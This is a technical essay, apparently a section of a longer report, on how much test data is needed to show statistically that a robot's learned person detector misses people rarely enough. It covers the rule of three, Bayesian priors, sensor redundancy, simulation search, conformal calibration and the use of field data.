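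The evaluator has to choose a row before the test begins. Someone who plans 3,000 encounters, sees one miss and continues to 4,700 has given the robot two chances to pass, so a robot exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a failed test. Depending on how serious the failure is, the developer has to modify the system and start a new test.

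*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with a larger number of misses. The goal is to show with 99.99% confidence that a car's software misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs. With 100,000 test images that each contain a stop sign, the software has to miss fewer than 149, so the measured miss rate has to be about a quarter below the target.

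That calculation assumes that the car only meets signs like those in the test. Kläs and colleagues also allow for a 0.05% chance that it is somewhere else, such as across the border in France, and assume, as the worst case, that it misses every sign there. That leaves 0.15% of the original 0.2% for the test and reduces the permitted misses to about 106. The same assumption matters much more when failures must be very rare. If a robot may miss only one person in ten million, and more than one encounter in ten million takes place outside its operating conditions, then under this assumption no amount of testing is enough.

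A test that permits no misses also rejects many good robots. A robot whose true miss probability is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one at a tenth of the limit fails about a quarter of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends fixing in advance both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. A test with 95% confidence that gives a robot at half the limit an 80% chance of passing takes about 19/p encounters, where p is the limit. This is more than six times as many as under the rule of three, and the test permits up to 12 misses.

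### Three million hours

If a robot has ten encounters an hour and is allowed one missed encounter per million hours, the tolerable probability of a miss is 10^-6 divided by 10, or 10^-7 per encounter. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 30 million encounters without a miss, or three million robot-hours. A single robot running day and night would need about 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would need 300 days.

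If one miss occurred during that time, a test planned to allow for one miss would have to run for 474 days in total. At the strict end of PL d, one failure in ten million hours, the fleet would need to run for 3,000 days, more than eight years, without a miss.

The limit of one in a million hours comes from the PFH for PL d. Using it here is an analogy, because engineers apply such limits only to random hardware failures. Kläs and colleagues nevertheless consider a failure probability meaningful for learned components. Some faults will remain in any such component, and chance determines when an input triggers one. For a person detector, chance determines which people appear in front of the fixed network. Applying the limit to every miss is also strict, because many misses don't lead to an injury.

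Three hundred days is feasible for a large manufacturer, but the conditions are difficult to meet. The robots have to be in ordinary use, so the manufacturer gets the evidence only after releasing them. During the test, a fleet exactly at the limit would fail to detect a real worker three times on average. Somebody also has to notice each miss, which is hard when nobody has labelled the data.

The software must also stay the same throughout the test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that updates and changing environments can invalidate the assumption of a constant failure rate. If the maker installs a new network every 30 days, each version completes three million encounters. A month without a miss then supports an upper bound of 10^-6 misses per encounter, or one miss per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. The earlier months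 count only if the maker can show that the update did not make the detector worse.

### Frames, encounters and people

A test set with 100,000 frames seems to offer a quick way to a low bound, because 3/100,000 is 0.003%. But if the frames come from 1,000 encounters with 100 frames each, they contain much less information than 100,000 independent frames. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

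effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here N is the number of frames, m the number of frames per encounter and ρ the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter. Each frame counts as an independent test if ρ = 0, while all the frames of an encounter count as one test if ρ = 1. With 100 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 · 0.5, or 50.5. The 100,000 frames are then equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.003% to 0.15%.

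The correction is hard to apply when the detector missed nobody, because the test then has no misses from which to estimate ρ. Using a value from another test assumes that the misses follow the same pattern. Counting encounters is safer. A thousand encounters with none missed give a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, whatever the correlation between frames. This bound also applies to missed encounters, which are what endanger people, while the other two bounds apply to single frames.

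In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how much the results depend on whether frames or whole recorded sequences are counted. They studied lidar-based car detectors on KITTI and nuScenes and set limits on the share of wrong detections, not on misses. They chose a threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the detector still met the limit under another, such as rain. They could show violations in several cases when they counted frames, but in none when they counted sequences. Neither dataset had enough sequences to show that a detector met any of the target limits.

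Encounters can also depend on each other, for example when the same few workers pass the same robot all day. The orchard images from NREC show only 11 people. If a detector recognised all 11, and they were a random sample of the people it will meet, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of people it never recognises would be 24%, because 0.76^11 is about 0.05. Photographing the same 11 people 10,000 more times would not lower this bound.

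### Estimates for automated vehicles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND on how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The report compares these vehicles with American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

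| What the test drives have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

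The first row follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8 is 275 million. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock call their estimates optimistic because they assumed that the human death rate was exactly known and stable, although it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in two decades.

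Young (2020), a safety consultant, disputes in *Automated Driving System Safety* that billions of test miles are necessary. He criticises the RAND model and two others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Using a different method, he concludes that the miles needed are "only in the millions" for California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where fatal crashes are rarer.

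The criticism applies only to the lower two rows of the table, which use that approximation; the first row comes from the binomial formula. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the test has to show. A driverless fleet can show that it is no worse than human drivers by driving a few hundred million miles without a death, but showing a modest improvement takes billions of miles.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, extended the calculation to perception. At the University of Wuppertal, they estimated how many labelled frames would show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Their range is enormous because they multiplied five uncertain factors:

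| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by humans per fatal accident they cause | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than humans the car has to be | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the tolerable risk available for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
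| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

The 250 million kilometres come from German statistics for 2019, with 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres. The tenfold higher figure allows for accidents in which several people die or no driver is at fault. Gottschalk and colleagues describe most of the other values as ad hoc assumptions. They spaced the frames this way because a car that was safe ten metres ago may not be safe now, while one metre makes little difference. They kept frames without other road users because fatal accidents involving driver assistance have also begun in situations that people would consider harmless.

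At 5 to 90 minutes of work per frame, labelling would cost between 1.16 trillion and about 518,000 trillion euros. (The paper's text gives a tenth of the upper figure, which does not match its table.) For comparison, Germany's economic output in 2019 was 3.5 trillion euros. Even the lowest estimate would become affordable only if the factors behind it were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

A robot maker with a limit of 10^-7 per encounter needs far less testing, because the limit is looser and applies to missed encounters instead of deaths. But labelling even one frame from each of 30 million encounters, at the lowest Wuppertal price of 0.775 euros, would cost about 23 million euros.

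### The older argument against relying on tests

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before learned perception. Civil aircraft systems must average fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software for a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. Such software fails once in ten billion hours on average, so running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

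They also examined a shortcut in which developers test a program, fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

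Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a system work for a time t0 without failure. The probability that it will work for a further time t is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After three million hours without a miss, the robot fleet therefore has a 50% chance of completing another three million without one, and a 25% chance of a miss within the next million. For the fleet to have a 50% chance of completing a billion more hours without a miss, it must already have completed a billion without one.

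Good engineering adds only limited confidence that a detector will meet its target. If a maker's last five detectors all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86%. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this optimistic, because a new product always differs from its predecessors. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but states that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

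Butler and Finelli apply this argument only to failure rates below 10^-7 per hour and call anything between that and 10^-3 moderate reliability. One failure in a million hours is therefore moderate, and a large fleet of robots can run for that long in less than a year. The limit per encounter is still strict. British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If an encounter counts as a demand on the detector, the robot has to fail 1,000 times less often than that.

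Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. They reject the frequent use of the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a probability below 10^-4 or 10^-5. They note that faster computers have made extensive simulated testing possible, but the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and judges each result correctly. For person detection, that judgement depends on the ground truth, and even carefully corrected labels are not complete enough to reveal one miss in ten million.

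### What prior evidence is worth

All the classical calculations ignore what was known about the system before the test. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, and that these should count. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include them in a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

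The prior is difficult to choose, and when a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice can determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below ε" and a lowest conceivable value for that probability. Of all the priors that fit, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence.

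For a test without failures, this worst prior has just two points. The confidence θ sits exactly at ε, so the system only just meets its goal, and the rest sits just above the tolerable probability p, so the system is only just too dangerous. These two cases are the hardest to tell apart. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the miss probability is no higher than p is

c = θ · (1 − ε)^n / (θ · (1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ) · (1 − p)^n)

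Solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(c · (1 − θ) / ((1 − c) · θ)) / (p − ε)

For the robot, p is 10^-7. If the developers aimed for a detector ten times better, ε is 10^-8, and reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of clean encounters:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Encounters without a miss | Days for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 571 |
| 50% | 33 million | 327 |
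| 80% | 17 million | 173 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 83 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out half convinced needs no fewer tests than the classical 30 million, although confidence means something different in the two methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible only if confidence is already relatively high. In the last row, the prior alone is enough, so no tests are needed.

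So the benefit depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, experience with similar systems and, above all, simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A maker whose robot also has a certified laser scanner can make such an argument for the people the scanner can see. A maker who relies on a camera alone would need strong evidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 100 million, and the benchmarks and staged tests described so far do not come close to providing it.

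If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the detector meets its goal and considers 10^-12 the lowest conceivable miss probability, one miss raises the requirement from 8.3 million encounters to about 123 million, compared with 47 million by the classical method. The increase is this large because, under the worst prior after a miss, a detector that meets its goal is practically perfect and would hardly ever miss.

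An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), shows the same effect for cars. With 43 deaths during the test, about the number expected over the five billion miles in one RAND example, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. The paper defends the extra testing on public safety grounds, because the other priors contain optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and finds that consecutive failures increase the necessary testing even further.

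### Many kinds of miss, each too rare to have been seen

Two robots can have the same miss probability but very different prospects of improvement. For example, one robot might miss people in only one kind of situation, which occurs once in a million encounters, while another might miss people in 1,000 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once in a billion encounters. Both would miss one person in a million, which is ten times the limit.

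In 30 million encounters, each robot will miss about 30 people. The first robot's misses all look alike, so a successful fix removes them all. The second robot's misses are nearly all different. If the engineers fix every one of them, about 970 kinds of miss remain, and the miss probability falls only from 10 × 10^-7 to 9.7 × 10^-7. This is the heavy-tail problem, in which most of the risk lies in situations that are each too rare to have appeared in the test.

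Conventional software behaves similarly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed bugs as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the most frequent faults had appeared first. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. The example fleet would encounter a fault like that about once in 12 years.

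The rule of three still holds when the tail is heavy. It bounds the combined rate of all kinds of miss, including those that have not yet occurred, provided that the test encounters are a representative sample of later ones. This condition easily fails when a robot moves to a new site. Workers in reflective heat-protection suits may account for one encounter in a billion in ordinary warehouses and one in ten at a foundry. If the detector does not recognise them, 300 days without a miss in warehouses are no evidence that the robot is safe at the foundry.

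*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) recommends reporting pedestrian detection separately for conditions such as low light, glare, crowds and people hidden by vehicles, and stating where there are too few cases for strong evidence. If a robot misses nobody in 100,000 encounters, but only 50 of them involve a person lying on the floor, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 0.003% overall but about 6% for people on the floor. Separate reporting works only for conditions that someone has listed. It also needs a reliable way to sort the images, and the paper warns that labels generated by another detector may share the blind spots of the one under test.

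## Ways to reduce the amount of test data

The example robot must miss no more than one person in ten million encounters, and showing this directly takes about 30 million encounters without a miss. Developers can try to test on fewer encounters by adding a second detector, measuring separately how often people appear, searching for misses in simulation, or calibrating the detector statistically. Each strategy replaces some of the test data with an assumption.

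### Adding a second detector

Suppose a robot has two detectors and stops if either reports a person. It then misses someone only if both detectors do. If each misses a fraction p of people and their misses are unrelated, the probability that both miss the same person is p². Two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million.

In practice, the misses may be related. Let X1 be 1 if the first detector misses the person and 0 if it doesn't, and let X2 be the same for the second detector. The probability that both miss is the expected value of the product:

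p_system = E[X1 · X2] = p² + Cov(X1, X2)

Each variable has a variance of p · (1 − p), so the covariance equals the failure correlation ρ times p · (1 − p). For small p, this gives

p_system ≈ p² + ρ · p

With p = 0.001 and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the pair of detectors misses about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many as without the correlation. When ρ is much larger than p, most of these misses come from the correlation, and adding the second detector divides the number of misses by only about 1/ρ, which is ten in this example.

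Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how far this would reduce the 1.5 trillion labelled frames in their best case for a car. With two independent subsystems, 52 million frames would be enough, and with three, 1.5 million. With two subsystems and a correlation of only 0.01, 37 billion would be needed.

The same reasoning gives the following numbers for the robot. Each detector has to pass at 97.5% confidence so that both results hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. Both detectors can process the same encounters.

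| Failure correlation | Permitted miss rate of each detector | Encounters in which neither detector may miss anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,200 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 370,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 million |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3.3 million | 11 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 6 million | 22 million |

To use the table, an evaluator has to know the correlation. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N encounters varies by about 1/√N. Confirming at 95% confidence that the correlation is below 0.0003, low enough for the first row to roughly apply, takes about 27 million encounters, nearly as many as the direct test. Such a small correlation can be measured only from encounters in which both detectors miss the person, and if the detectors are independent, this happens once in ten million encounters.

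Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how correlated the errors of neural networks are. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or animals and machines in tiny photographs (CIFAR10). The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on different images lowered the correlation most, from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while using different architectures and starting weights made almost no difference. Among the eighth of the images on which the networks were most certain, the correlation was close to 1, though this figure is probably based on few errors.

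Penalising shared errors during training helped only up to a point. A mild penalty reduced the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving the networks different views was more effective, with a mean correlation of about 0.25 without any penalty when five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

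These were simple classification tasks that did not involve detecting people. The results are good evidence that developers cannot assume independence, but the correlations do not apply to a robot with a camera and a lidar.

### How often camera and lidar miss the same person

A more relevant measurement comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the driving dataset nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The published shares are enough to calculate the failure correlation:

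| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| All objects at 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| All objects beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

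The second row is the most relevant to a slow robot, although it includes cars and traffic cones as well as people. Within ten metres, combining the sensors would reduce the share of missed objects from 15.6% with lidar alone to 5.2%. That is a worthwhile improvement in safety, but independent sensors would allow a far larger reduction in test data.

The miss rates look alarming partly because of how detections are scored. A detection counts only if its outline, seen from above, overlaps the person's real outline with an IoU of more than 0.3. If the person's outline is half a metre square, a detection that is off by 27 centimetres fails. The correlations also depend on the two detectors chosen, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and may change as detectors improve. Once developers have fixed the misses peculiar to one sensor, many of the remaining misses could involve people who are hard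 for both sensors to detect.

Cameras and lidars have different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects camera detectors more than lidar detectors, and that lidar detectors are better at finding pedestrians who are moving. But occlusion makes pedestrians harder for both to find. A pallet that hides a worker from the camera will usually also hide them from a lidar mounted beside it.

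Weather is another shared cause. In the simulated conditions used by *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog, rain, snow and strong sunlight disturb both the camera and the lidar, and night is the only condition that affects just the camera. Faults can also arise after the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed frames that corrupt the data before the software combines them. A radar still measures distances when the sun blinds the camera, but it cannot compensate when the software processes old data.

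Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, suggest making independence more plausible by testing each combination of weather and scene layout separately. Light determines a camera's signal but should hardly affect a lidar's, so once these conditions are fixed, the remaining disturbances should be at most weakly related. The nuScenes figures partly support this. The correlation is 0.40 for all objects together but only 0.16 within ten metres, so distance explains some of it. An evaluator would still have to identify and separate the other shared causes.

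For redundancy to reduce the amount of test data, each detector must also be able to stop the robot by itself. If one network combines the camera and lidar data, as in many modern designs, there is only one detector to test. A robot that stops whenever either detector reports a person also stops for the false alarms of both. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove many of these stops, but the robot would then miss anyone whom either detector missed.

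### Counting people and misses separately

The rate of missed encounters is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the probability of missing each one. An evaluator can measure these separately, using inexpensive site records to count encounters per hour and staged or recorded encounters to estimate the probability of a miss. This saves the most test data when the robot rarely encounters people.

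Vaicenavicius and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simplified car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects. The target is fewer than one collision per million kilometres, at 90% confidence. The developers split this into two claims: there is less than one object per 1,000 kilometres, and the car fails to brake for fewer than one object in 1,000. If both true values are half the limit, the following amounts of data give each test an 80% chance of success:

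- 15,922 samples of the perception system's performance;
- 26,498 kilometres of road on which somebody has counted the objects.

If the two tests are independent, the car has a 64% chance of passing both. A direct test would require 2.3 million kilometres without a collision, and the same car would have a 56% chance of passing it. Splitting the test in two reduces the required distance almost ninetyfold.

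The calculation also avoids assuming that frames are independent. The car fails to brake only if its perception system gets the distance wrong in every frame until it is too late to stop. The probability of several things all happening can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, so

P(no braking) ≤ smallest error probability of any single frame

This is much more cautious than multiplying. For the nine frames that Kurzidem and colleagues considered, the safe bound is 25%, while multiplying gives 4 × 10^-6.

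Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the optimistic product to show that a system is unsafe. Suppose a robot has ten encounters an hour, nine frames in which to notice each person and a miss rate of 25% per frame. Even if misses in different frames were independent, it would fail to notice someone 4 × 10^-5 times an hour, about 40 times the limit. Misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true rate is probably higher, and the developer can reject the detector without further tests.

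Splitting the risk does not reduce the test data needed for a busy warehouse robot, because the limit of 10^-7 already assumes ten encounters an hour. It does help for a driverless tractor in a closed field. If a person enters the field only once in 1,000 hours, the tractor is allowed to miss one person in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that it meets this limit.

This method assumes that the people in the perception test are like those who appear in use. Suppose the 3,000 test encounters involve adults walking upright in daylight, but the people who enter the field are mostly mechanics crouching beside a broken implement. If the detector misses 10% of them, the tractor will miss a hundred times as many people as its limit allows. The product of the two measurements can therefore be wrong even when each measurement is correct.

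The choice of samples also must not depend on the detector. For example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues rule out taking frames only when the system estimates that an object is within a certain distance, because this would exclude many cases in which the system failed to notice the object. They present their car as a teaching example in which there are no moving objects and unnecessary braking does no harm. They concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to discover a rare combination of bad conditions in a complex system whose workings are not understood.

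### Searching for misses in simulation

Most randomly chosen test encounters are easy, so a developer can learn more from each test by concentrating on difficult ones. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes a three-step method for doing this without losing the link to real operating conditions. The method draws on a 2026 research paper.

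First, the developer updates a statistical model after each simulated test to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and runs the next tests near that boundary. Then the developer draws some test cases from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary operation. Finally, importance weights correct for the overrepresentation of difficult cases.

If f(x) is how likely a situation x is in ordinary operation and q(x) is how likely it is in the test, a miss in that situation has the weight f(x)/q(x). The estimated miss probability is the sum of these weights over all misses, divided by the number of tests.

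Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a worker crouching in poor light, and the detector misses 1% of these workers but never misses anyone else. The true miss probability is one in a million, so a developer simulating ordinary encounters would need about 100 million of them to see 100 misses. If half the simulated encounters involve a worker crouching in poor light, 20,000 encounters produce about 100 misses. Such workers are about 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in real life, so each miss has a weight of about 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The estimated miss probability is 100 · 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million.

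The weights correct only for situations that the search found. In the example, 10,000 of the tests are ordinary encounters. If none of these contains an unexpected miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the combined rate of all other kinds of miss, which is 3,000 times the robot's limit. To lower this bound, the developer has to simulate more ordinary encounters or justify the claim that there are no other dangerous situations. The heavy-tail problem makes that claim hard to defend.

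DNV reports that the method produced tighter bounds than ordinary random testing in simulations of one car following another and of a drone holding its height. Neither study involved detecting people. The boundary is much harder to learn for images of people, because an image of a crouching worker can vary in thousands of ways, while a car's distance and speed are only two numbers.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses a simpler search for robot arms that pick up objects. Kim, whose company develops the software, first spread 20,000 simulated tests evenly over conditions such as friction and the weight of the object. Kim then concentrated another 10,000 tests on the ranges where one of the robots succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. These additional tests slightly improved a model that predicts failures. But Kim does not weight the results by how common each condition is in a factory, so they are useful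 for finding weaknesses but not for estimating a failure rate. The search also looks for these ranges one condition at a time, so it could miss a failure that requires an unusual combination of conditions.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle to simulated testing than realism. The study's 30,000 simulated tests took less than 14 hours on one workstation. At that speed, 100 workstations could run 30 million encounters in six days, although simulations with realistic camera images of people would probably take longer.

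Kim also reports a case where results transferred badly. A robot control model succeeded in 97.65% of tests in one simulator but in none of 68 tests in another. Kim attributes the difference to the simulators, but the model had been trained for the tasks in the first simulator, while the 68 tests came from Kim's own set of industrial scenarios. The change of tasks could therefore explain the gap as much as the change of simulator.

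For person detection, a simulator has to reproduce what the sensors would record, including reflections, dirt on the lens and the way wet clothing reflects a laser beam. Simulators usually simplify these effects. For example, *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* simulates rain by altering the images, removing lidar points at random and slightly shifting the others. Real rain may remove points in patterns that affect a detector more. A simulator that disturbs the camera and the lidar independently will also make their misses look less correlated than they are, so it cannot show that the two sensors miss people independently.

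One approach is to use another neural network to make simulated images look more like photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues consider this promising but point out that the number of figures and objects, and the variety of surroundings, would still be limited. Physical tests are a more direct check. If the search finds that the detector often misses crouching workers, testers can stage 300 such encounters with the real robot. If the robot misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate in that situation is 1%. If a count at the site shows that one encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker, this situation adds at most one miss per million encounters. This combination of search, staging and counting needs little data for each known danger, but unknown dangers require other evidence.

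### Statistical guarantees by calibration

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled examples to choose a safety margin that will be large enough in a stated share of new cases. It works for any detector, but an unreliable one will need a large margin. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a four-legged robot that has to cross a room without hitting chairs.

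A pre-trained network draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. For each of 400 simulated rooms, the team calculated how far the software would have to extend the boxes on every side to cover all the visible chairs from every one of 2,000 possible robot positions. This distance is the room's score. To allow failures in a share ε of new rooms, the basic method sorts the N scores and uses as its margin

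q = the ⌈(N + 1) · (1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 rooms and ε = 15%, this is the 341st smallest score. If the new room and the calibration rooms come from the same distribution, then

P(score of the new room ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is an average over all the sets of calibration rooms the team might have drawn. A developer has only one set, which may be unusually easy, so Dixit and colleagues chose a slightly larger margin to get a stronger guarantee. With 99% probability over the choice of calibration rooms, the extended boxes cover all visible chairs, from every position considered, in at least 85% of new rooms. If the planner never routes the robot through space that might be occupied, at least the same share of journeys will be collision-free.

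The worst-position rule matters because the robot's route determines what its camera sees. For comparison, the team calibrated a second version on the average position, which reduced the margin from about 75 to 5 centimetres. In tests in 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with the smaller margin mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. When the team made the planner give more weight to progress towards the goal, these mistakes rose to 64% of rooms, although collisions fell to 2%. With the 75-centimetre margin, the robot never collided under either setting and misjudged the free space in at most 2% of rooms.

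The team then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, using the 73-centimetre margin taken from the simulation. The robot was safe in 90% of the trials, while the version calibrated on the average position collided in half of them. The result is consistent with the promised 85%, but 30 trials are too few to confirm it. With three unsafe trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe share is about 24%, which is above the 15% allowed.

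To apply this method to people, developers would have to solve two problems. First, extending a box helps when the detector has put someone in slightly the wrong place, but there is no box to extend when the detector misses the person entirely. Second, the robot treats as occupied only the area that its successive observations have in common, so this area gradually shrinks. That is valid for a chair, but a person can walk out of the remaining area into space that the robot considers free. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to static obstacles.

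A developer could address the first problem by calibrating the confidence threshold instead. Dixit and colleagues outline this option for other kinds of perception model. For each calibration encounter, the developer would record the highest threshold at which the robot would still have reacted in time. The developer would then use conformal prediction to select a threshold low enough to keep failures to react in time within the permitted share of new encounters. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and there may be no usable threshold if the detector assigns some people a score close to zero.

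For very rare misses, however, calibration needs as much data as testing. The formula gives a finite margin only if N is at least 1/ε − 1. With fewer examples, the margin is infinite, and the robot must treat the whole room as occupied. For a limit of one missed person in ten million, the basic guarantee therefore needs about ten million calibration encounters. The stronger guarantee, at 95% confidence, needs 30 million, the same number as the direct test. Calibration is a practical way to show a success rate of 85% or 99%, but not one of 99.99999%.

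The guarantee also depends on new environments resembling the calibration ones, so Dixit and colleagues built their simulated rooms from models of real furniture. A margin calibrated in tidy offices has no guarantee in a cluttered workshop, and the calculation does not detect when a robot moves from one to the other. Even among similar rooms, the 85% is an average. If 10% of the rooms are dark and the margin is too small in all of them, the guarantee still holds as long as the margin is too small in no more than 5% of the well-lit rooms.

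## Finding missed people in field data without labels

Testing and calibration both require a record of where people were during each encounter. Robots in ordinary use have far more encounters than any test includes, but nobody keeps such a record for them. When a robot misses a person and drives on, its log looks the same as if nobody had been there.

Field monitoring means collecting and analyzing evidence that robots in use have missed people. It depends on a second source of information, such as another sensor, data from an earlier or later moment, a different model or a human.

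### Traces in the robot's own records

The most direct sign of a missed person is a disagreement between sensors. For example, a lidar measures something the width of a leg moving at walking pace two metres ahead, but the camera's detector detects nobody. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) describes a similar conflict on the road. A vehicle compares its own detections with a list of objects sent by a roadside sensor unit. When the vehicle detects a bicycle that is not on the list, the software sharply lowers its estimate of the unit's reliability, then raises it slowly as later lists match the vehicle's detections.

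If several sensors cover the same area, software can calculate a miss ratio for each. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) does this for overlapping radars along a four-lane highway and for two lidars at an intersection, to identify a faulty sensor.

Comparing sensors reveals people whom one sensor found and another missed, but not people whom every sensor missed, such as a worker behind a pallet. It also flags objects that aren't people, such as a trolley that the lidar measured.

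A second trace is a gap in a track. If a track ends on open floor, far from any door or shelf that could explain the disappearance, and a new one begins a second later and a metre and a half further on, the detector has probably lost the same person for that second. This only works for people the detector found at some point, because a person it never found leaves no track.

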